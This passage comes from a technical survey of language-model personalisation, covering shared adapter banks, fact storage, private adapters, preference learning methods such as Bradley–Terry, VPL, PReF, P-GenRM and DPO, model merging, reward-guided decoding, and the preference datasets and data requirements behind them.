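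| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Tweet paraphrase, ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP's shared parts take up 151 MB and each user's code takes 16 bytes, so a million users would need about 167 MB instead of 8.4 TB. This total excludes each user's history, which LINEUP also uses. The operator must store either the history or a vector computed from it. The vector would add only about half a kilobyte per user.

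LINEUP personalises mainly by using the user's history to choose among candidates it learned from other people. Without the eight-number code, film-tagging accuracy was 63.4%, and it fell to 49.7% when candidates were chosen at random. The code added much less. An estimated code raised accuracy from 63.4% to 63.9%, and the ten training steps raised it to 64.5%.

For tasks like these, then, the answer to the question in the paper's title is no. However, the tasks are narrow, and Sui and colleagues train a separate bank for each. The tasks also mostly test habits, such as how a person tags, rates or phrases things, and many people have similar habits. A shared bank could not learn facts specific to one person from other people's data, such as that Mr Hale started apixaban on Tuesday.

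### Storing facts apart from skills

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) presents a method for storing facts of this kind. It needs a model with a special design, called Engram, in which a few layers can look things up in a large table. The last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model reads. To store a fact, the system finds the rows that belong to a trigger phrase, perhaps "Mr Hale is taking", and sets their values (about 16 rows in all) so that the model continues with "apixaban". Everyone shares one LoRA adapter, trained on other users, which helps the model reason with stored facts.

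A hundred facts take up 88 KB, while the private LoRA adapter that Li used for comparison takes up 14.2 MB. In a sentence containing the trigger, writing a fact left the model's internal state unchanged at every other position. The combined system was on average 5.6 times as accurate as private adapters on questions that require reasoning about a fact.

Exact matching keeps the edits local, but a question worded differently leads to other rows, so the system must store a fact once for every phrasing it expects. Maya's request about Mr Hale's fall, for example, doesn't contain the words "is taking", so the row alone would not put apixaban into her handover note. A row also can't combine two facts. It can supply the name of a user's doctor, but not where that doctor works, unless someone has stored that too. Since no Engram model was publicly available, Li had to train new ones, the largest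 with 1.2 billion parameters. Adding the table to an existing assistant requires further training of the model itself.

### Where adapters fail

An adapter with 4.2 million parameters can memorise a short history. If Maya has written 20 notes of 15 tokens each, the training data is 300 tokens, and the loss can approach zero without the model learning anything that helps with note 21. Liu and colleagues name overfitting to limited or noisy data as the main remaining risk of adaptation. The PLoRA paper raises the opposite concern, that a private adapter with few examples will learn too little. Both can happen, depending on how long the training runs. When Sui and colleagues gave private adapters a single record each in a news-sorting task, the F1 score was 0.536, the same as with no personalisation. LINEUP reached 0.560 from the same record because it only had to choose among patterns it had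 already learned.

Private adapters can also make the model worse. In Tan and colleagues' tests, they lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.376 to 0.353 on tweet paraphrasing and from 0.283 to 0.208 on writing posts about a given topic. One adapter trained on all users' data also lowered the topic-writing score, to 0.248, even though it had plenty of data, so overfitting may not explain that drop. The tweet result may come from the form of the history. An adapter trained only on finished tweets, as in the OPPU experiments, is trained to write tweets but not to reword them.

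This is a mild case of interference with instruction following. A LoRA adapter is part of all the model's computation, whatever the user asks. When Li trained private adapters on users' facts, the model's average prediction error on unrelated text more than tripled, from 0.73 bits per byte to about 2.5. The training was heavy, at 1,500 steps per fact, and the model was small and not instruction-tuned. On that model, the adapters made answers to indirect questions worse for 85% of users. On four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they made answers worse for at most 20% of users and better on average. A capable model evidently tolerates a good deal of disturbance, but none of these tests directly checks whether it still follows instructions.

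For Maya, the more likely problem is that the adapter will apply her note-writing style to other tasks. It has learned from her notes to be brief and leave out reasons. If it stays on when she asks why a patient's dose has changed, it will make the answer more like a note, but she prefers answers that explain. The obvious fix is to turn the adapter on for drafting and off for questions, but the system would then need to recognise which one she is asking for.

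Adapters also stop working properly when the operator replaces the base model. The matrices A and B are corrections to one particular W₀. A new model's W₀ has different values and often a different size, so the old correction either doesn't fit or corrects the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because retraining every user's adapter may cost too much. With a hypernetwork or a shared bank, the operator would need only one large training run before generating new adapters or refitting the short codes. In either case the operator needs the users' histories again, so it can't delete Maya's notes once it has trained her adapter. A written profile or a store of notes would work with the new model straight away.

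## How does preference learning fit a model to one person's judgements?

When the assistant shows Maya two answers and she picks the longer one, the system can record the question, both answers and her choice. She has written nothing, so a model has no text to imitate. Preference learning uses such choices to estimate how much she would like an answer she hasn't seen, and then makes the model favour answers with high estimates.

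### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of these methods start from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that people usually, but not always, choose the answer with the higher reward. The probability that someone prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves only the difference between the two rewards:

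P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a reward that is 2 higher gives 0.88 and one that is 2 lower gives 0.12.

Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the loss:

L = − Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the person picked and y_l is the one they rejected. In practice, r is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

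For Maya, a much simpler r is enough. Suppose each answer has two features, detail and formality, and its reward is w₁ × detail + w₂ × formality.

| | Detail | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weights start at (0, 0), so both rewards are 0 and P(A) is 0.50. Maya picks A. One step of gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, changes them by:

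step size × (1 − P(A)) × (A − B)

The difference A − B is (0.5, −0.4) and 1 − P(A) is 0.5, so a step of size 1 gives the weights (0.25, −0.2). Answer A now has a reward of 0.16 and answer B has a reward of −0.045. The rewards differ by 0.205, so P(A) rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

The factor 1 − P(A) makes each update smaller when the model already gave the person's choice a high probability. Even so, ten steps on this one choice would raise P(A) to 0.80, and further steps would move it closer to 1. Developers can prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large weights.

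A single choice also can't show why Maya made it. Answer A was both more detailed and less formal, so the update reinforces both qualities. Perhaps she only wanted the reasons and doesn't care about formality. To find out, the system would need her choice between two equally formal answers that differ in detail, or between a detailed formal answer and a brief informal one.

### One reward for everybody, or one each

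Omar, a pharmacist on the same ward, sees the same two answers and picks B. If the weights start at zero, his choice moves them by (−0.25, 0.2), the opposite of Maya's update. If a pooled model trains on both choices together, the gradients cancel, leaving the weights at (0, 0) and P(A) at 0.50. With separate weights, P(A) becomes 0.55 for Maya and 0.45 for Omar, so the system starts to fit each person's preference.

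The pooled estimate of 0.50 correctly describes the two of them together. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that, in general, a flexible enough pooled reward model learns the share of people who chose each answer. They also prove that the model's estimate is further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's. If three of four users always prefer A and the fourth always prefers B, the pooled estimate of 0.75 for A is off by 0.25 for the three and 0.75 for the fourth.

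*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences in taste as noise around one agreed ranking. More data from the same users would not help, because a single reward is the wrong model for a mixed population even with unlimited choices to learn from, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). That paper extends the model of choice to include how long people take to decide, which Bradley–Terry leaves out.

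The personal version gives the reward a third input, the user u:

L = − Σ log σ(r(x, y_w, u) − r(x, y_l, u))

Fitting two weights for each user is easy, but a real reward model can have billions of parameters, and no single user makes enough choices to train one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which separate models needed about 25 times as much data per user as a model that shared most of its parameters across users. The methods below therefore learn most of the reward from everyone's choices and only a small part from each user's own.

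### A vector for each user

Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, gives every user an embedding, a small set of learned vectors that the system places in front of the request as a soft prompt. If the user has also written a description of themselves, the system includes it too.

They offer two main ways to connect users. In the first, each user's embedding is a common embedding plus a personal offset:

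e_u = e_0 + o_u

The common part e_0 captures what users agree on, which might include factual accuracy, so Maya's choices are needed only to learn how she differs. In the second approach, each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of a few shared embeddings that represent typical users. The operator stores only Maya's mixture weights for her.

A new user who has given no feedback gets e_0, and therefore an unpersonalised model. PLoRA uses user embeddings in a similar way, but trains them on texts or ratings the user produced rather than on choices between answers.

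### Inferring a user's taste from a few choices

P-RLHF has to train a new user's embedding. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaces that training with an encoder, a network that reads a few of the user's choices and estimates a vector z representing their taste. The vector is called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. Training repeats four steps:

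1. Pick a user and a few of their choices.
2. Run the encoder on these choices. It outputs a probability distribution over z, from which the system draws one value.
3. Use the reward r(x, y, z) to predict the same user's choice between two other answers, and compute the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Add a penalty if the distribution is far from a standard one, which discourages the encoder from being too certain on the basis of a few choices.

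For a new user, the system only has to run the encoder. The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is, so the system can ask about the pair that would reduce the uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards could vary widely between users. One user's rewards might range from −1 to 1 and another's from −50 to 50. This matters little when the system compares two answers for one person, but if it trains a single language model on everyone's rewards, the second user will have far more influence. They fixed this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the answer would beat other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1.

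One experiment on language data used two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest one. With a small GPT-2 model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. But the data excluded pairs on which the two users agreed, so a pooled model could hardly do better than chance. With four simulated users, who sometimes agreed, VPL predicted 61.5% of choices correctly and the pooled model 53.5%.

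Real people seem to be much harder to tell apart. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested VPL on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers during live conversations with language models. VPL correctly predicted 64.3% of their choices, and a pooled model 64.4%. Real users agree on many pairs, and most people in PRISM made only a few judgements, so a personal model may have little advantage there even if their tastes differ.

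### Personal weights on shared rewards

Maya's example assumed that somebody had already chosen detail and formality as the features. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, learns the features from data. It gives each answer several base rewards φ, which all users share, and gives each user a weight λ for each one:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u¹ φ¹(x, y) + λ_u² φ²(x, y) + … + λ_u^J φ^J(x, y)

To learn both parts, PReF starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Each cell records which answer the user picked. PReF factorises this table into user weights and base rewards, as a film recommender does with a table of ratings, and then refines both with the Bradley–Terry loss. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the base rewards learned from simulated users. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely matched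 traits they had built into the simulation.

For a new user, the base rewards are already known, so PReF only has to fit the J weights. For each question, it picks the pair of responses for which the user's preference is most uncertain given their earlier choices. After Maya picked A over B, for example, it might show her two responses that differ only in formality. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

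Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices between pairs of answers. The system used the first 15 choices to learn the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to those weights. Volunteers didn't know that the two halves served different purposes. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

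This is good evidence that people liked the adapted answers, but weaker evidence that they liked them because the answers suited their individual preferences. If most people prefer slightly more detail than GPT-4o gives, adding detail for everybody would also win more than half the comparisons. A better control would adapt some answers to another volunteer's weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this control for predicting choices. It compares how accurately each user's choices are predicted by a reward fitted to that user and by one fitted to another user chosen at random, and counts only the difference as the gain from personalisation.

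PReF also needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. In PRISM, users wrote their own prompts and so judged different answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add judgements from language models simulating users. They name the lack of overlapping human data as the main limitation of their experiments.

#### A better place to start

Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, also gives each user personal weights on shared base rewards, but it learns the weights a new user starts with. Suppose most users like detail but are divided about formality, so the learned starting weights are 1 for detail and 0 for formality. Before Maya or Omar has chosen anything, P(A) is 0.62 for both. One update step raises Maya's to 0.66 if she picks A, and lowers Omar's to 0.56 if he picks B. Omar's weights move further because B was the less likely choice.

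Training works in two loops. The inner loop takes one gradient step from the shared starting weights, using a tenth of one user's choices. The outer loop checks how well the resulting weights predict the user's other choices, then adjusts the starting weights and the base rewards so that predictions after a single step improve. Users whose choices the model still predicts badly count for more in the outer loop, since otherwise training would mostly serve people with common tastes.

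Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM users, who had six conversations each on average. They trained on half of the users, treated the other half as new, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. The method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for the pooled model.

Even this small gain may not all come from personalisation, because the best version of the method used features from a newer pretrained reward model, while the pooled model appears to have used the older one. With the older features, Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9%, only half a point better than pooling. Without the learned starting weights, it scored 63.1%, worse than pooling. Fitting weights to a few choices per user can therefore easily make predictions worse than pooling if the starting weights are poor.

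The experiments also suggest that real data supports only a few personal weights. Cai and colleagues found little benefit from using more than two base rewards, while Shenfeld and colleagues found that results improved up to about six on a version of PRISM with simulated judgements. Simulated users probably follow their assigned preferences more consistently than people do, and Shenfeld and colleagues had 40 choices from each simulated user.

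*PerSPL* (2026) also trains on a large pool of answers that nobody has judged. It estimates which of these a particular user would prefer and uses the estimates alongside the user's real choices. This provides more training examples for users who have made few choices, but the model also trains on any mistaken estimates.

### A reward model that writes down its criteria

The methods so far describe Maya with numbers that she can't read. P-GenRM, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, developed at Alibaba, is a language model that writes out its evaluation before giving a score. It receives the current request, three of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes:

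1. a short description of the user, as far as it matters for this request;
2. a list of criteria, each with a weight;
3. a score for each candidate answer on these criteria.

P-GenRM might give most weight to reasons and accuracy for Maya's question about a changed dose, and to brevity for a request to draft a note. In an example from the paper, one PRISM user gets different criteria for music recommendations than for a discussion of moral responsibility, where the criteria include willingness to explore several viewpoints. Other reward models can also distinguish these cases because they take the prompt as input, but they have to learn the difference from the data, whereas P-GenRM can infer from the request what is likely to matter.

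Training has three stages. First, the model learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Then reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring the user's chosen answer above the rejected one and for writing criteria that cover what the user said they wanted. The last stage gradually adds more of the difficult pairs and rewards only correct scoring.

P-GenRM can score an answer by writing several evaluations and averaging the results. It can also include evaluations based on the choices of similar users, whom it finds by sorting all users into 50 groups.

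The test used real choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM users, selected because their preferences seemed suited to personalisation. These are the results for models with 8 billion parameters:

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations for the user and 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

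The advantage of a single evaluation over the pooled model is larger on Chatbot Arena, but it is better established on PRISM, where the standard errors are about 0.6 points, compared with about 2 on Chatbot Arena. The PRISM figure equals that of Meta Reward Modeling, but the two teams selected users and pairs differently, so the methods may not be equally accurate.

Evaluations from similar users are a poor substitute for the user's own. With eight evaluations from similar users and none from the user, accuracy on Chatbot Arena fell to 66.9%, slightly below the pooled model's.

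Maya could read the criteria and point out a mistake, which is an advantage over a vector. But the criteria are guesses based on three choices, so they could be plausible and still be wrong. Writing the criteria also makes P-GenRM slower than a model that outputs a score directly.

### Training the language model on the reward

A reward model only scores answers. To change what the assistant writes, the operator can train the language model to earn high rewards, which is the last step of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a user u, the aim is to maximise:

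E[r(x, y, u)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before this training. The KL term measures how far their probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the penalty for that. For a given reward, the best possible model gives each answer the probability:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y, u)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives Maya a bare answer 70% of the time and one with reasons 30% of the time, and her rewards for these are 0 and 1. The share of answers with reasons rises to 41% with β = 2, 76% with β = 0.5 and almost 100% with β = 0.1. With a small β, the model's answers therefore depend heavily on the reward model being right about her.

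There are far too many possible answers to calculate Z(x), so the operator can't apply this formula directly. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Doing this separately for each user would take a great deal of computation. Poddar and colleagues instead train one model that takes the latent variable z as an input, using many values of z. The operator can then give the trained model the z inferred from Maya's choices. Poddar and colleagues tested this step on simulated robots, but for language they tested only the reward model.

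### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, avoids having a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best model so that the reward stands alone:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

They then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), so the term that nobody can calculate cancels. This leaves a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

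L = − log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

At the start, π and π_ref are the same, so both logarithms are 0 and the predicted probability of Maya's choice is 0.50. If training raises the log-probability of the answer she picked by 1 and lowers that of the other answer by 1, then with β = 0.1 the difference is 0.2 and the predicted probability is 0.55. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model's output can deteriorate badly without this weighting.

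P-DPO, the training method for P-RLHF, adds the user embedding to the model's input. One part of its loss trains the model to predict each user's choices with that user's embedding. The other part trains it to predict the same choices with only the common embedding, so that the model also works for users who were not in the training data.

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using ten users with simulated preferences. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because an empty summary is the shortest possible, and no empty summaries appeared in the training data. The result shows that the model learned the simulated rule. But a person who keeps choosing the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary,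 so the result also shows that training can push a preference far beyond the choices it was learned from.

GPT-4o, playing the part of each user, then judged answers from models trained on PRISM. Across 70 users and 256 conversation turns, P-DPO beat ordinary DPO 65% of the time. This version of P-DPO had no written information about the users, so it must have learned something useful from their choices, at least by GPT-4o's estimate of what they wanted.

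Jin (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, argues that common rules for choosing training pairs, such as pairing the answers to which the model assigns the highest and lowest probability, can make personalisation worse. Jin's method picks pairs for which the DPO update moves the model in a direction that increases the user's expected satisfaction, and it improves on standard DPO in tests of personalised writing.

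### Merging models

Training a language model for every combination of preferences soon becomes impractical. With ten preferences that each have two options, there are 1,024 combinations. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, train one model per option, which would be 20 models in this case, and combine them when a user needs them. The merged parameters are a weighted average:

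θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_nθ_n, where the weights add up to 1

If a parameter is 0.2 in the model for detailed answers and 0.6 in the model for friendly ones, merging the two models with equal weight gives 0.4. All the models start as copies of the same model, which helps keep their parameters compatible.

Jang and colleagues used three pairs of opposing preferences for answers: simple or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained six models by reinforcement learning, one for each preference, and merged three at a time, one from each pair, to serve all eight combinations. When 24 crowdworkers compared the answers of six methods, the merged models won 55% of their comparisons on average, and a single model trained on all the combinations won 59%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 55% and the single model won 52%. Merging therefore seems to make answers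 only slightly worse, if at all, and adding a new preference requires training only one more model.

The method doesn't learn what Maya likes, though. The training judgements came from GPT-4, which was given instructions such as "prefer the more concise answer", and users have to state which options they want. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead infer the weights from a user's choices. With 100 choices from each simulated user, their merged models won 92%, 77% and 64% of the decided comparisons with an equally weighted merge in three sets of tests. The researchers also estimate a range of plausible weights, which shows how uncertain the inferred weights are.

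### Reward-guided decoding

The last approach leaves the language model as it is and uses the reward while the model writes. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, describe a simple version. At each step, the system takes the k most probable next tokens and gives each one a score:

score(v) = log-probability of v + w × reward of the text so far with v added

It then adds the token with the highest score and repeats. Suppose Maya has asked about a patient's medicine, and the answer so far is "Do not give tonight's dose". The model can end the sentence or give a reason.

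| Next token | Log-probability | Maya's reward | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.65 | −0.6 |
| "because" | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

At w = 0.5 the sentence ends, and at w = 1 the answer continues with a reason. The two scores are equal at about w = 0.71.

The operator can serve another user by using that user's reward, without changing the language model. If Maya's tastes change, updating her reward changes the next answer. Each answer takes more computation, because the reward model has to score k continuations for each token. In Khanov and colleagues' tests, k = 10 worked about as well as k = 40.

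In tests with a reward model trained on pooled judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, raising the weight w increased the average reward of the finished answers only up to a point, after which the reward fell. Very high weights also made the answers less coherent. One suggested explanation is that the system starts to pick tokens that score well immediately but don't lead to a good answer. A reward model trained on complete answers may also misjudge half a sentence. *PAD* (2024) addresses this by training a personalised reward for individual tokens, which estimates the total reward that will follow from each one.

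An even simpler method, best-of-N sampling, generates N complete answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. The reward model scores only complete answers, but the operator has to pay to generate all N. PReF used this method in some of its tests.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, greatly reduce the computation needed for the selection. Their scoring network has at most 30 million parameters, compared with about 8 billion for the reward models they tested, because it reuses vectors that the language model has already computed. It can also guide the choice of tokens, but does so only where the language model is uncertain. On nine datasets, it selected texts closer to the user's own than general reward models did.

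This network is trained to predict how many words a candidate shares, in the same order, with the text the user actually wrote. It guides the output as a personal reward does, but the method is a form of imitation. If trained on Maya's notes, the network would probably favour terse answers to her questions, as an adapter would.

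## What data does each approach need, and how much?

Maya writes notes every day because her job requires it. She chooses between two answers only when the assistant shows her two and she has time to read both. An operator will therefore usually have plenty of data for prompting and adaptation, and much less for preference learning. Here is one record of each kind:

| Approach | One of Maya's records |
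|---|---|
| Personalised prompting | "Mr Hale. Started apixaban Tuesday." |
| Personalised adaptation | Input: a request for a note saying that Mr Cole fell by his bed at 3:15 a.m. and grazed his elbow. Target: "Mr Cole. Fell by bed 03:15. Grazed elbow, dressed." |
| Preference learning | Prompt: "Why is Mr Cole's dose lower today?" Answer A: "The doctor halved it this morning." Answer B: "The doctor halved it this morning because his kidneys are clearing the drug more slowly." Choice: B |

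The system can put the fact about Mr Hale into a prompt as it stands. Training an adapter usually requires an input as well as a target, and Maya's note probably has no input because nobody asked her to write it. The operator can have a language model invent a suitable request for each note, or train on the notes alone and risk an adapter that writes notes but doesn't follow requests for them. The preference record has to include the answer Maya rejected, because training compares it with the one she chose.

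| | Personalised prompting | Personalised adaptation | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a record | A fact, a past text or a summary | An input and the text or label that followed | A prompt, two or more answers, and a choice or scores |
| Who produces it | The user, sometimes with a model that summarises | The user | A model writes the answers and the user judges them |
| Where it comes from | Mostly ordinary use | Mostly ordinary use | Mostly asking |
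| Amount per user | One relevant record can be enough | Unclear for a private adapter; one record can help with a shared bank | Roughly 10 to 300 choices with other users' data, thousands without |
| Other users' data | Needed only for trained parts, such as soft prompts | Needed for shared banks and hypernetworks, but not for a private adapter | Needed in practice |
| A new user with no data | Gets the ordinary model, or writes a short profile | Gets the shared model | Gets the pooled reward |

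It is unclear how much data a private adapter needs, because the evidence covers only users with a single record, who gained nothing, and OPPU's test users, who had the longest histories. Maya would need a number of notes somewhere between the two.

### Real judgements and simulated ones

Research on preference learning depends on a few public datasets, and real people made the judgements in only some of them.

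PRISM comes closest to what Maya's assistant might record. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries fill in a survey about themselves and then talk to language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The system recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers to score at each turn. The dataset contains 68,371 scored answers from 8,011 conversations.

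Scores contain more information than choices. If a participant scores four answers 90, 60, 55 and 10, a researcher can derive six preference pairs and also see that the middle two were close. But one person's 60 may be another's 80, and scoring takes more thought than choosing. PRISM's survey and conversations took 70 minutes on average and produced only about 50 scores per person. PRISM also instructed its models to keep their answers to 50 words, so its data can't show much about a taste like Maya's for longer answers with reasons.

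Reddit TL;DR has far fewer people and many more judgements from each. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes 64,832 comparisons, in which paid labellers chose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. Later researchers have used more comparisons; Cai and colleagues used about 3,750 labelled pairs from each of 40 annotators.

Stiennon's team, though, wanted labellers to apply a shared standard rather than their personal taste. The team defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read it, trained the labellers to judge summaries as the researchers did, and monitored agreement throughout. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This is a sensible way to train one summariser for everybody, but it removes much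 of the variation that personalisation needs.

In the other two datasets, models made the judgements. P-SOUPS, which Jang and colleagues used for their merged models, contains GPT-4's choices between answers to 10,000 prompts. Its six preferences come in opposed pairs, so the choices conflict by design.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight answers from strong models to each of 10,402 prompts, so that no answer would be obviously bad. They simulated each user's preferences with a weighted sum of the scores from 10 existing reward models. Suppose one reward model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers A, by 1.6 to 1.4, while a user with equal weights prefers B, by 2 to 1.

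Random weights can produce any number of such users. In a population of 1,000, the most popular answer won a majority for only about half of the prompts. When a reward model instead judged on behalf of 500 written personas, this rose to close to 90% of prompts, so the personas mostly agreed. Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a way to test algorithms, and don't claim that they behave like people.

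### How much do users disagree?

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in three of these datasets. It used the five TL;DR annotators with the most judgements.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 real | 8 simulated |
| Pairs on which at least one user disagrees with the others | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
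| How often each user agrees with the majority | 51% to 59% | 81% to 87% | 33% to 93% |

The 87% for PersonalLLM makes its users look more divided than they are. One of the eight users agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so that user alone creates disagreement on the other two-thirds. Three or more users disagree with the majority on only 16% of pairs. A personal model could therefore help that one user a great deal, but most of the others much less.

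Where users agree, a pooled model can learn what they all want, so a personal model has nothing to add. If Maya and Omar agree on nine pairs out of ten, separate rewards can help only with the tenth, and only if each chooses consistently, because no model can predict a choice that Maya would reverse the next day. Dong and colleagues therefore define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the user's consistency with herself.

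They suggest that people's consistency is probably no higher than 90%. A model that always predicted the majority's choice on TL;DR would be right 81% to 87% of the time, depending on the annotator, so personalisation could probably add at most 3 to 9 points. In their experiments, personal reward models helped most on P-SOUPS and made little difference on TL;DR.

Ordinary users may be less consistent than the TL;DR labellers, who had more training and an easier task. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models at once. Afterwards, the participants scored and ranked the four conversations. The conversation they scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, although they made both judgements in the same session. When conversations were compared in pairs, the scores and rankings agreed in nearly 80% of cases.

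Dong and colleagues think that TL;DR and PersonalLLM reflect natural disagreement better than P-SOUPS does. They are surely right about P-SOUPS, but that doesn't make the other two realistic, since TL;DR used labellers trained to agree and PersonalLLM used no people. PRISM has the right kind of participants, but they mostly judged answers to different prompts, and the researchers steered many conversations towards controversy. For PRISM's US sample, Kirk and colleagues estimate that even the best single model would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time against three others picked at random. That figure reflects both people's tastes and chance variation in how well each model answered. None of the four datasets measures how often nurses or pharmacists would disagree about the answers they get at work.

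### How few choices are enough?

Training a separate reward model for one person typically requires thousands of that person's choices, according to Shenfeld and colleagues. Methods that learn from other users first can work with far fewer.

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small network to a language model and trains that network on the preferences of many groups, where a group can also be a single person. At each training step, the network receives some of one group's preferences and predicts the rest. Given some of a new group's preferences, it can then predict the others without further training. The network takes in each prompt and answer as a single vector, which leaves room in its input for many examples.

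Zhao and colleagues tested GPO mainly on predicting how 22 US demographic groups and people in 14 countries had answered multiple-choice opinion surveys. The answers are real people's opinions, but not their judgements of model-written text. The figure of 30 to 300 pairs comes from Dong and colleagues, who gave GPO that many choices from each new user in PersonalLLM. GPO came close to the accuracy of separate reward models trained on each user's complete data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user did only slightly better than pooling.

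Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that PReF needs to ask each user 10 to 20 questions. With 5 choices from each simulated user, the answers it selected beat the original model's 77% of the time. This rose to 83% with 10 choices and 85% with 20, so most of the benefit came from the first few choices. Even in the test on 28 volunteers, PReF had learned its base rewards from simulated users.

| Method | Choices from each new user | Where the shared part came from | Who the new users were |
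|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 30 to 300 | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| PReF | 5 to 20 | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| PReF | 15 | Simulated users | 28 volunteers |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 50 | 20 TL;DR annotators, 100 or 150 pairs each | 20 other TL;DR annotators |

These numbers would be worse for real people, because the simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are perfectly consistent. Each choice they make is reliable evidence of what they prefer. Suppose an assistant has to learn only whether Maya prefers detailed or brief answers. If she always picks the kind she prefers, one choice is enough. If she picks it 80% of the time, a single choice is misleading 20% of the time, and the majority of five choices is right 94% of the time. The assistant would also have to learn her other preferences.

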